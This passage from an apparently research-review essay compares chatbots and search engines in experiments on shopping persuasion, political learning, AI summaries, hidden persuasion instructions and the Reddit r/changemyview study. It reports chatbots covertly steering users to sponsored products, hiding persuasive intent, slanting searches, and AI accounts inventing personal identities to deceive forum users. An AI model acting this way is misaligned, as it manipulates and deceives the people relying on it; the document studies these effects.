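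One group used an ordinary search page that listed ten books at a time, with two sponsored ones at the top. The other groups talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. It offered five books at a time, with the sponsored one first. In one chat group, the chatbot kept to the catalogue's descriptions, while in another it had instructions to steer people towards the sponsored books. A few weeks later, the researchers tested two more versions of the persuasive chatbot, one with a warning and "Sponsored" labels and one with instructions to hide its intent.

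The researchers also asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the percentage of the books people named that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who had noticed no bias.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
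| Chat, instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, instructed to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Salvi and colleagues' main finding is that a persuasive chatbot nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored products, from 22.4% with search to 61.2%. But the chatbot was also instructed to persuade, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chat. Another group used a neutral chatbot that, like the search tool, only placed sponsored books first. Their rate was 4.4 percentage points higher than with search, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the instruction to persuade raised the rate by another 34.4 points. Salvi and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to the models' persuasion rather than the conversational format.

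The format may still have had some effect. The published margins of error are consistent with anything from a slight decrease to an increase of about 10 points when people moved from search to neutral chat. Even an increase that large would be less than a third of the effect of the instruction.

The search page is also a weak baseline, because its 22.4% was not statistically distinguishable from the 20% expected by chance. Putting a book first hardly helped to sell it, although biased rankings had strongly affected votes in experiments on the search engine manipulation effect. People choosing a novel already know what they like, whereas most of the American participants in the election experiments knew almost nothing about the candidates. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, while a real shop would promote books that suited the customer. The chatbot tripled the result of an advertisement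 that barely worked, so its advantage over a good advertisement could be much smaller.

No group saw a search page with persuasive descriptions, so the experiment cannot show whether the conversation itself was necessary. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a short written message had about two thirds of the effect of a political conversation with the same model. A results page with enthusiastic descriptions of the sponsored books and dull descriptions of the rest might have worked nearly as well as the chatbot.

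### Labels and hidden persuasion

The warning and labels lowered the rate of choosing sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The labels may have helped, since the margin of error includes a reduction of up to about 12 points, but more than half of the people who saw them still picked a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants noticed which books had labels without realising that the chatbot's arguments were slanted too.

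Only 22% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias. Those who did could usually tell which books it had favoured, as 80% of the books they named were sponsored. When the chatbot hid its intent, it persuaded fewer people, but still about twice as many as expected by chance.

The researchers then offered everyone $1 in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuaded participants wanted the books they had chosen. That may be true of some, but about two thirds of all participants preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. Many apparently didn't care much which book they had chosen, and they may be easier to persuade than someone choosing a mortgage.

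After learning which books were sponsored, participants could reconsider whether to keep their book or take the dollar. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, by 3.2 points in the group with the neutral chatbot, and by 1.2 points in the search group. The drop in the search group could be due to chance. The neutral chatbot and the search page had promoted books in much the same way, so people may be less forgiving of advertising from a chatbot, but a gap of 2 points is weak evidence for this.

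### Choosing a night out

A chatbot with nothing to sell can also affect what people choose. Allu and Kagan (2026, *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*) had 362 residents of New York and New Jersey choose a live event from about 4,000 Ticketmaster listings. Some used drop-down filters and a search box, some used a chatbot that could recommend only events from the same listings, and some had both. To measure how much participants valued their choice, the researchers asked them to choose repeatedly between a ticket and sums of up to $50. One in 20 participants received the ticket or money they had chosen in one of these decisions, which gave participants a reason to answer honestly.

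People with only the chatbot valued the event they chose at $24.97 on average, compared with $27.93 for people with only filters and $30.44 for people with both. Only the difference between the chatbot group and the group with both was statistically significant. The evidence against chat is stronger for satisfaction and speed. Chat users were less satisfied with their event than either other group, and they took about 50 seconds longer to choose than people with only filters.

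Allu and Kagan attribute this to the chatbot's lack of a menu of event types. Users had to guess what was available, so they searched too narrowly or requested events that were not in the listings. Writing requests also seems to have made them less patient, because they often took one of the first suggestions. People who already knew which artist or team they wanted did just as well with the chatbot. Using a newer model made no significant difference, although all three models received the same retrieved events and differed only in how they worded the replies.

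In the book experiment, though, people were more satisfied with chat than with search. The design of the search pages may explain the different results. Ticketmaster-style filters show customers what kinds of events exist, whereas a reader with an empty search box has to think of a query, much as a chat user does. Results from one search page may therefore not apply to another, let alone to Google.

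### Learning political facts

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of what people learn from chatbots and search. The researchers, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, asked UK residents to rate their agreement with 16 statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Half of the statements were true. Participants then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model), and rated the statements again. Their ratings on the other two topics showed how much their answers would have changed without research.

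Of the 2,858 people in the study's trials, only 1,147 took part in the comparison of chat and search. Research with either tool increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones. On the statistical model's scale, the average gain from research was 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02. Chatbot users finished slightly sooner, in about 18 minutes compared with 20.

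This is good evidence that the chatbots did not leave people badly misinformed, but weaker evidence that the two tools are equally good. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance that a difference between −0.05 and 0.05 would be negligible. The result shows a negligible difference only if the whole margin of error fits inside that range, and theirs ran from −0.09 to 0.13. They treat this as support for equality, but it is inconclusive, because the true difference could favour search by about a third of the average gain or favour chatbots by half of it.

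Other experiments had similar results. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey assigned people in two nationally representative American samples to ChatGPT, Google or no help, and tested them on crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help. They did not differ substantively from Google users in learning or confidence, but they understood the material better.

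*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) compared a chatbot, a static alternative and a set of links with a control group in three countries. The chatbot improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones by 0.097 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, while the links improved it by 0.019, which was not. The 0.078 difference between them could be due to chance, so these results don't establish that the chatbot worked better than the links. All three treatments reduced people's willingness to share false claims by almost exactly the same amount.

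A chatbot may do better when it has a reliable document to work from. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave Californian voters either a chatbot with access to the official guide to the state's 2024 ballot measures or a traditional digital guide. The chatbot improved voters' answers to in-depth questions and made them less overconfident. However, the experiment did not compare chat with web search, because a voter guide is a single official text.

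Luettgau and colleagues ran a separate trial with 1,711 people, in which some versions of GPT-4o were told to be persuasive or sycophantic. These versions changed factual beliefs no differently from the standard one. This is surprising, since models told to persuade clearly changed opinions in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. One possible explanation is that the persuasive version argued for a side picked at random. It would have supported some true statements and some false ones, so its effects on people's accuracy could have cancelled out.

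The chatbots in the main comparison could not search the web, and the search group had no AI summaries. Chatbots have since added web search, and search engines have added AI summaries. The comparison also covered topics with plenty of good information, so the result might not hold for a new supplement or an obscure legal question.

### Giving advice after reading a summary

In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) tested whether people understood a subject well enough to advise someone else, rather than whether they could recognise a true statement. In seven experiments, 10,462 participants learned about a subject from either an AI answer or web links, then wrote advice about it.

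*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the main experiments. In one, 1,104 people used Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden so they could advise a friend. Those who used ChatGPT spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They then put less thought into their advice, which was shorter and more like other participants' advice.

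To rule out differences in the information ChatGPT and Google supplied, Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people the same results whatever they typed, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In another experiment, people researched a healthier lifestyle on Google, using either its AI Overview or the ordinary results. The summaries still led to thinner advice, and people who read them reported shallower knowledge even when the summaries included live web links. So the difference seems to come from reading material that has already been put together, and not only from the facts or the brand.

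The effect carried over to the people receiving the advice. Price (2025) reports in *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* that 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had researched it. They found advice based on AI answers less helpful, informative and trustworthy than advice based on web searches, and were less willing to follow it. These ratings are stronger evidence than the writers' own sense of how much they had learned, which could reflect the effort they had made.

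*Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024), an earlier experiment, also found that language models reduced students' mental effort compared with search engines, at the expense of depth. But short, unoriginal advice can still be good. A friend planting a first vegetable garden may need only five correct instructions. Hedrih adds that the participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, so people advising a real friend might have worked harder.

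### Why the results on learning differ

In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) tested whether chat also weakens people's understanding of a debate. They gave each of 194 people one of four familiar questions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Participants listed arguments for and against and explained their own opinion, both before and after researching the question with a search engine or a GPT-5-mini chatbot.

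Chatbot users listed 2.77 new arguments on average and search users 2.58. On a five-step reasoning scale from 0 to 4, chatbot users scored 2.82 and search users 2.85. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers had planned to compare the total number of arguments before and after, but counted only new ones because most people did not repeat their earlier arguments.

| Study | People | Task | What the researchers measured | Result |
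|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 1,147 | Research two political issues | Belief in true and false statements | No clear difference |
| Melumad and Yun | 10,462 in seven experiments | Learn about a subject, then give advice | Self-rated learning, the content of the advice, and readers' ratings of it | Web links did better |
| Yu and Karatoprak Ersen | 194 | Research one familiar debate | New arguments and quality of reasoning | No clear difference |

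The smallest study, by Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, could easily have missed a real effect. They chose their sample size to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, which is large for this kind of experiment. Their published margins of error range from chatbot users finding 0.4 fewer new arguments than search users to finding 0.8 more. Melumad and Yun's gardening experiment, with 1,104 people in two equal groups, could usually detect a difference a third as large as the one Yu and Karatoprak Ersen planned for.

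The results differ partly because the tasks made different demands, not only because of sample size. Someone can mark a statement about immigration as false after reading one clear sentence, but writing useful advice requires them to choose and organise what they have read, and a summary is already selected and organised. The debate topics were probably too familiar to reveal much difference, since most adults have heard the main arguments about school uniforms.

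The time people spend may also affect how deeply they learn. Melumad and Yun's participants spent less time learning from AI answers than from web links, whereas those in the smaller study spent longer with the chatbot, 479 seconds compared with 329. If chat produces shallow learning mainly because people finish sooner, the effect should disappear when they spend longer. This remains a guess because none of these experiments fixed the time people spent. For now, it is reasonable to conclude that a chatbot can teach simple facts about as well as a search engine, but that people who need to explain a subject to others may be better off reading several pages about it.

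### Opinions after reading an AI summary

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues tested whether an AI summary on a results page changes what people think of the subject. They showed 2,004 Americans a mock search page about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone given the same topic saw the same 12 results, of which four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word GPT-4o summary of either the benefits or the harms, but not both. The control group saw no summary.

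Summaries of the benefits made attitudes more favourable by 0.25 standard deviations, and summaries of the harms made them less favourable by 0.27. A shift of that size would move a person about 10 places from the middle of a group of 100. The summaries changed opinions just by selecting four of the 12 results below them and repeating their content in a single voice. They added no new information, and people who saw a summary did not spend significantly longer on the page.

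Only the summaries of harms clearly affected people's intentions and support for policies, by 0.21 and 0.23 standard deviations. A summary's position mattered less than its presence. Summaries of harms affected attitudes more when they were at the top of the page than in the middle, but neither kind of summary had a significantly stronger effect on intentions or policy support when it was at the top. Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the subject and on those who trusted AI.

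Every AI summary in the experiment was one-sided, while the control page was balanced. No group saw a balanced summary or a slanted set of links, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the summaries' slant from that of their format, and it doesn't show that AI summaries are more persuasive than links in general. People also couldn't click on the results, which made it harder to check the summary against a full article. The 0.25 is therefore a fair estimate of the effect a slanted summary can have on an otherwise balanced page, but too high for summaries that give both sides.

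Chatbots and search engines seem to affect opinions much more similarly when neither is instructed to take a side. Luettgau and colleagues also measured agreement with progressive and conservative opinions. Researching a topic made people more progressive on average, by about the same amount with chatbots as with search engines, although the margin of error was again wide. Without the search engine group, the researchers could have mistaken this shift for an effect specific to chatbots.

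Opinions also changed at similar rates in Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's comparison. About two thirds of people in each group kept exactly the same opinion after their research. Five of the 98 chatbot users and three of the 96 search users switched to the opposing view.

### How the question narrows the answer

What both tools show depends on what the user asks. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, studied how this affects beliefs in 21 studies with nearly 10,000 participants. Someone who suspects that caffeine is harmful may search for "caffeine risks", while someone who loves coffee may search for "caffeine benefits". A search engine that answers each query well will show them different evidence, so each may keep roughly the same beliefs even if every page they read is accurate.

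Leung and Urminsky found this effect for topics as different as nuclear energy, crime rates and bitcoin, and in a study where people's choices had real consequences. It appeared with both Google and ChatGPT, but most of the studies that established it used Google, and finding it in both does not show which has the stronger effect.

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), an early experiment by Nikhil Sharma, Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao, found that people asked more one-sided questions when using a conversational search system than when using ordinary web search. The effect was stronger when the chatbot shared the user's opinion. The systems tested are now old, but the way people phrase questions may have changed less than the models. The narrow requests that Allu and Kagan observed in 2026 suggest that an empty chat box can still limit what people look for. However, a request for a concert reveals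 less about a person's beliefs than a question about nuclear power.

Even narrow searches can reduce false beliefs. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* describes an experiment about ethnic Koreans in Japan, in which searching online reduced false beliefs on average, whatever goal the researchers had given people. The reduction was largest among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and had been told to search with a particular conclusion in mind. However, searching also made people's feelings towards South Korea and Korean residents more negative.

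Scientific American reports that warning people about the bias in their own search terms had only a small effect on their final opinions, but two changes to the search algorithm helped. One always returned broad results, and the other mixed broad results with results for the words the user had typed.

The same approach worked for chatbots. According to PsyPost's *Scientists show how you're unknowingly sealing yourself in an information bubble*, Leung and Urminsky built two versions of a chatbot on the same model. One answered only the question asked, while the other also covered pros and cons. People changed their beliefs more after using the broader version and found its answers just as useful and relevant. Developers therefore have some control over how narrow a chatbot's answers are. Biz New Orleans' *Tulane Study Reveals Online Searches Reinforce Bias* reports that 84% of people surveyed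 were interested in a feature like a "Search Broadly" button, though fewer might use one.

A search engine and a chatbot could both fail the tenant whose flatmate owes rent by accepting the assumptions in the tenant's question. A tenant who asks "How do I confront a flatmate who is avoiding me?" is assuming that the flatmate is avoiding them and that confrontation is the answer. A search engine may return five articles on confrontation, and a chatbot may combine them into a plan. Either could instead suggest that the tenant first find out why the rent is late.

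### What a chatbot can do that a results page cannot

Much of the apparent difference between chat and search disappears when both tools have similar content and neither is set up to persuade. The clearest remaining difference is that a chatbot can tailor its message to the person. In the book experiment, the persuasive models linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 percentage points more often than unsponsored ones. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where this gap was larger.

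Tailoring had little effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, adding less than half a point on average. This can be reconciled with the book experiment, because a reader's taste in novels is a good reason to recommend one novel over another, but a person's age or party is not a reason to think a policy will work. Personal advice is probably closer to the book experiment, since good advice to the tenant depends on the details of the quarrel. But the models in the book experiment chose their own tactics in each conversation, so the link between tailoring and sales may not be causal.

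A chatbot also describes every option itself. When Salvi and colleagues examined the transcripts, the tactics most closely associated with users choosing a sponsored book were those that made the other books less attractive. The models were 55 percentage points more likely to add caveats to unsponsored books than to sponsored ones, and 42 points more likely to give the unsponsored books flat, minimal descriptions. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They rarely made outright false claims.

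An advertiser who buys the top place on a search results page usually cannot rewrite competitors' descriptions. Similarly, a person who recommends one answer in a forum thread does not write the other replies. Readers lose this protection when a chatbot summarises the thread, because the chatbot writes the description of every answer it includes.

How much contact users have with sources is the least settled difference between chat and search. Melumad and Yun's results suggest that people learn more when they find and combine sources themselves, and that adding links to a summary does not restore the benefit. However, search users may read fewer sources than expected. In Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's comparison, search users made an average of 4.2 queries and clicks combined. Since everyone had to enter at least one query, they clicked on at most 3.2 results on average.

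*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found that using language models in everyday browsing was associated with individuals exploring more of the web, and with a change in which parts of it got their attention. This does not show that chatbots caused the exploration, since people who take them up may be more curious to begin with. But it suggests that experiments allowing only one tool exaggerate the separation between chatbots and search.

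None of these experiments varied how much forum text a chatbot had learned from or looked up. Researchers could test part of the question by adapting the method Melumad and Yun used for gardening advice. They could give some people links to Reddit threads about a flatmate's unpaid rent and others a chatbot's summary of the same threads, then ask both groups what they would do about the flatmate. Any difference between the groups would come from how the forum material reached them.

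## Field experiments: persuasion in ordinary use and on Reddit

In most persuasion experiments, researchers choose the topic and pay people to discuss it. In ordinary use, people may never raise that topic, and if they do, they can change the subject or leave the conversation. Field experiments try to measure influence under these conditions.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that took sides

For one such experiment, Velez and colleagues built their own assistant, with web search, voice and file uploads, so they could change its instructions without users seeing. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Participants had the first four weeks to get used to the assistant, partly through paid tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Those who already used another chatbot could bring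 over a file of their preferences.

In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income. The other 1,738 used the ordinary version. The researchers also assigned 632 of those 1,738 to have one openly persuasive conversation during a final survey. About 81% of each group answered the survey. Participants earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

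The hidden instruction told the assistant to watch for talk of jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, then add one or two sentences for or against basic income, at most once per conversation. If no opening came up, the assistant was not to mention the subject. A second model checked the replies, and the software deleted a closing paragraph if its mention of basic income seemed forced.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday conversations about work and money. But the quiet arguments moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. The confidence interval for the quiet arguments ran from zero to 0.069. The result is statistically significant by the one-sided test the researchers had planned, but borderline by the more usual two-sided test.

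The researchers also asked one question about basic income in each of seven weekly surveys. They detected no effect in any week and saw no sign of one building up, which is evidence against the idea that small nudges steadily accumulate.

### How much of the gap rare exposure explains

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the treated group to come across the subject of basic income. After five weeks, only a third had. For all three groups, the researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested conversation topics about money. These changes raised the share to 60% by the end, which would otherwise have taken another 11 weeks. Even then, the assistant had mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations.

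If the whole effect came from the 60% who met the subject, and the other 40% did not change at all, the average effect on those who met it was:

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

The researchers' own figure of 0.068 is slightly higher because they counted only conversations that argued the assigned side, and so divided by 0.51.

Rare exposure therefore cannot explain the whole gap. If the brief mentions had persuaded the people who encountered them as much as the open conversation did, the average effect would have been about 0.18 (0.51 × 0.36), more than five times the measured effect. The brief mentions must also have been much less persuasive, or their effects must have faded before the final survey.

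Both explanations are plausible. The quiet conversations had a median of 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas some people had heard the quiet argument weeks earlier. The instruction's average effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, but these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

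Fading alone probably doesn't explain the difference. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, around 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, about 0.14 standard deviations would be left, twice the estimate for people who heard the quiet argument. Velez and colleagues did not measure how long either effect lasted, because they cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later when the first effect was so small.

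Hearing the argument more often did not seem to make it more persuasive either. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the assistant to make the argument. The third of the treated group with the most predicted openings heard it in an average of 1.87 conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. Their attitudes moved no further. This is a limited test of repetition, because the difference is only about one brief mention.

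The assistant also presented the two sides unequally, although its instructions differed only in which side to argue. People assigned to hear arguments for basic income had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for those assigned to hear arguments against it. The opposing arguments often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits. The researchers say that arguments in favour were easier to bring up naturally. The models could also have been biased, and this experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

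### When people did discuss the subject

A smaller test on the same platform suggests that a hidden instruction can work better if people discuss the subject. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues told one version of the assistant to argue that social media is good for mental health, and another to give a balanced account. They then paid people to discuss social media with the assistant.

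The one-sided version moved attitudes 0.168 standard deviations further in favour of social media than the balanced version did. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, or 60% of the original effect, although the researchers had already removed both instructions. After about nine weeks it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

People mainly changed their beliefs about harm. They became less likely to believe that heavy social media use harms young people's mental health, or that scientists agree social media is harmful. Their views on banning social media for children under 16 did not detectably change. A chatbot can therefore change what people think the evidence is without detectably changing their opinion on a policy.

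The hidden instruction also directed the assistant to word its web searches to find evidence of benefits, and then to feature and cite those sources. Someone using a search engine may also type a one-sided query, but they can see how it is worded. A chatbot can slant the query before it searches, and its answer may still include genuine links. The experiment did not separate the effect of the slanted searches from that of the slanted argument.

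### What users noticed

A company that tried quiet persuasion might lose customers. In the basic income experiment, people in the treated group were slightly more likely than those with the ordinary assistant to say that their assistant seemed biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) or was trying to persuade them (0.13). They were also slightly less willing to recommend or keep using it (0.11 for each). But their trust in the platform was no lower, and they did not send significantly fewer messages during the eight weeks.

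Open persuasion was much more obvious, increasing people's sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them by 1.55 standard deviations. A chatbot that raises politics at every opportunity may also attract public attention, as Grok did in May 2025 when it brought up South African politics in unrelated conversations.

Velez and colleagues also used a preference model to score replies written under the two kinds of instruction. The model scored the openly persuasive replies 0.41 standard deviations lower. Training on ratings might therefore discourage a chatbot from lecturing its users about politics, even though it can also encourage the chatbot to agree with them.

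### Two readings of the small effect

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracy. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to argue more often or more forcefully, which users and outside auditors would notice more easily. The researchers expect even smaller effects on polarised issues and in prominent elections. Their design partly supports their conclusion, because they paid people to use the assistant regularly and added features that steered conversations towards the economy.

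But the experiment tested only one issue, for eight weeks, with a discreet instruction. The researchers accept that a company could have a larger effect by training a model to persuade or by giving it slanted sources. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which could have made them more cautious than ordinary users.

A more basic limit is that most participants had not asked about basic income. When a tenant asks a chatbot whether to confront a flatmate about unpaid rent, the whole answer is advice on that question, rather than a sentence added to a conversation about something else. If the model has learned from forum threads to favour confrontation, that tendency can affect the advice directly. Its influence might be greater than in the experiment, because the tenant wants advice, or smaller, because nobody has told the chatbot to argue for anything.

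Small average effects can also add up across many people. The quiet arguments moved attitudes by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. If a chatbot with a billion users had the same average effect, the total change would equal 50 million people each moving by one point. That is probably too high for a single political issue, because participants were paid to have ten conversations a week and most users are not. It also assumes that the company pushes everyone in the same direction, whereas this experiment pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. Still, Velez and colleagues agree that an effect this small could matter in a close election.

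### How many people will talk politics with an AI

Simon (2026), who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these obstacles to limit both harmful and beneficial uses of AI persuasion for the foreseeable future.

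A figure reported in a *Science* news feature in August 2026 seems to support him. It comes from Chen and colleagues, who ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering a dollar to people willing to discuss politics with an AI. They wanted to find out how much it would cost to recruit voters for persuasive conversations. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and only 73 wrote at least two.

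The 0.9% figure is the response rate for one advertisement. People ignore most advertisements, and many of those who didn't respond may have scrolled past this one without reading the offer, so the rate doesn't show how many refused to discuss politics with an AI. It is useful to a campaign that has to find its own audience, but we can infer little from it about people who already use a chatbot and might ask it about an election.

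Chen and colleagues also estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, depending on how a campaign recruited people, and $100 with YouTube advertisements. Simon cites the chatbot's lower cost as a sign that persuasion has become very cheap.

This comparison depends heavily on one assumption. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would remain when people saw it as a real advertisement. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, and assumed that the chatbot would lose none of its effect. At $50 per thousand views and an effect of 5 percentage points in the experiment, the two answers give:

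at 1%: $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01) = $100 per persuaded voter

at 14%: $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.14) ≈ $7 per persuaded voter

Based on the median expert's answer, the chatbot would cost at least six times as much as the advertisement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they were conservative in their treatment of the videos and may have been generous in their treatment of the chatbot. They also doubt that a campaign could easily expand these methods. At the same response rate, showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

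Campaigns had similar difficulty in the 2026 midterm elections. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that in one campaign that used AI chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of the people targeted replied. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most about 3 in every 1,000 people targeted. Tadepalli doesn't compare this with the reply rate for texts from human campaigners, which may be just as low.

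Tadepalli goes further and argues that persuasiveness in experiments does not carry over to the real world. He points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet polls underestimated support for Democrats in key races. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because many things affect an election result and most of that money went on advertisements, not conversations.

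Figures from ordinary use are more informative. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues more broadly accounted for 5.75%.

A small share of conversations can still involve many people. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 80 in eight weeks. If election questions made up 0.5% of everyone's conversations and came up at random, about a third of users would ask at least one in that time. The true share of users is probably lower, because people interested in politics are likely to ask most of the questions.

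Chatbots should have less trouble reaching people on personal subjects, because people who want help with a budget or a difficult flatmate start the conversation themselves. On the platform Velez and colleagues built, everyday money and work came up in 4.5% of conversations, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

### AI accounts on r/changemyview

People who post on r/changemyview ask to hear arguments. The forum describes itself as a place to post "an opinion you accept may be flawed" (Ho, 2025). The software developer Willison explains in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that a team from the University of Zurich used dozens of accounts to post AI-written replies there from November 2024 to March 2025 without telling anyone. The team's draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), presents the work as a response to warnings that malicious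 actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion.

In this experiment, AI wrote to people on the forum who thought they were talking to other people, rather than summarising a forum for a chatbot user.

The accounts replied to more than a thousand discussions. Gülen (2025), in *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI’s quiet power to persuade*, describes three kinds of reply:

- For "generic" replies, the model saw only the title and text of the post.
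- For "personalised" replies, it also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity and political orientation, which another model had guessed from their Reddit history.
- For "community aligned" replies, the researchers used a model they had trained further on comments that had earned approval in the forum.

Posters on r/changemyview award a delta (∆) to a comment that changes their view, and the researchers counted a reply as successful if it earned one. In an example from the headset maker VIVE, a poster gave an AI reply a delta and thanked it for raising points they had overlooked.

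The draft reported that the AI replies succeeded three to six times as often as human comments. Personalised replies succeeded most often, at 18%, which implies about 3% for humans. Gülen puts this performance in the top 1% of the forum's users. The community-aligned replies did worse than the other two kinds but better than the average human.

The results cover nearly 500 conversations, after the researchers excluded those with deletions. If each of the three kinds of AI reply made up a third of these, the 18% would represent about 30 deltas, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between 18% and 3%, but it could explain small differences between the three kinds.

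The comparison with humans has more serious problems. The researchers did not assign people to write competing replies to the same posts. An ordinary user may leave a quick question or a joke, while the AI accounts were trying to change the poster's mind. A fairer test would compare the AI with people making the same effort. If the researchers removed deleted discussions from the AI's record but not from the human one, that could also have raised the AI's success rate.

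The AI accounts could also invent personal experience, an advantage that honest people do not have. In some comments they claimed to be a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The researchers had reviewed the comments before posting them, supposedly to prevent harmful or unethical content. The invented experiences, rather than better arguments, may explain part of the measured success.

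A delta is also a limited measure of influence. People award it publicly, after choosing to write on a forum where they are expected to reconsider their views. It may mark a small concession, or politeness towards a stranger who seems to have suffered. Delta counts do not show whether posters kept their new opinions, or whether the replies affected people who only read the discussion.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, considers the experiment unethical but thinks this makes it more realistic, since people who use AI to manipulate others will not ask for consent either. Linch was struck more by how easily the AI accounts lied than by their success rate. The experiment is therefore useful as a test of deception, but it is a poor guide to ordinary chatbots, whose users know they are talking to a machine.

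Linch also compares the result with a test in which OpenAI had people rate arguments its models wrote in the style of r/changemyview. GPT-4o did better than about 78% of human writers in that test, compared with about 98% in the live experiment. But the two percentages measure different things. OpenAI's raters judged how persuasive an argument seemed, and Chen and colleagues note that such judgments rarely match an argument's actual effect on opinions.

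The university's ethics committee had approved the experiment, but nobody on the forum had consented to it, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI-generated content. The moderators learned of it only when the researchers told them afterwards. In April 2025 the moderators informed the forum's 3.8 million members and called the experiment "psychological manipulation". The researchers replied that the risk was low and that understanding AI persuasion could help protect communities from malicious uses.

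Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company also issued what 404 Media described as "formal legal demands" against the researchers. The university stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers then decided not to publish the full study, so outsiders have less detail to check its claims against.

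The community-aligned replies are the closest this experiment comes to testing whether training on forum data makes a model more persuasive. The researchers had trained that model on comments the forum approved of, yet it earned fewer deltas than the model that received only the post. This resembles Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that imitating successful conversations barely improved persuasion. The result does not rule out an effect of forum text, because the generic model was probably also trained on Reddit posts during pretraining. The extra training may have taught the other model to write like a typical forum member, who seldom changes anyone's mind.

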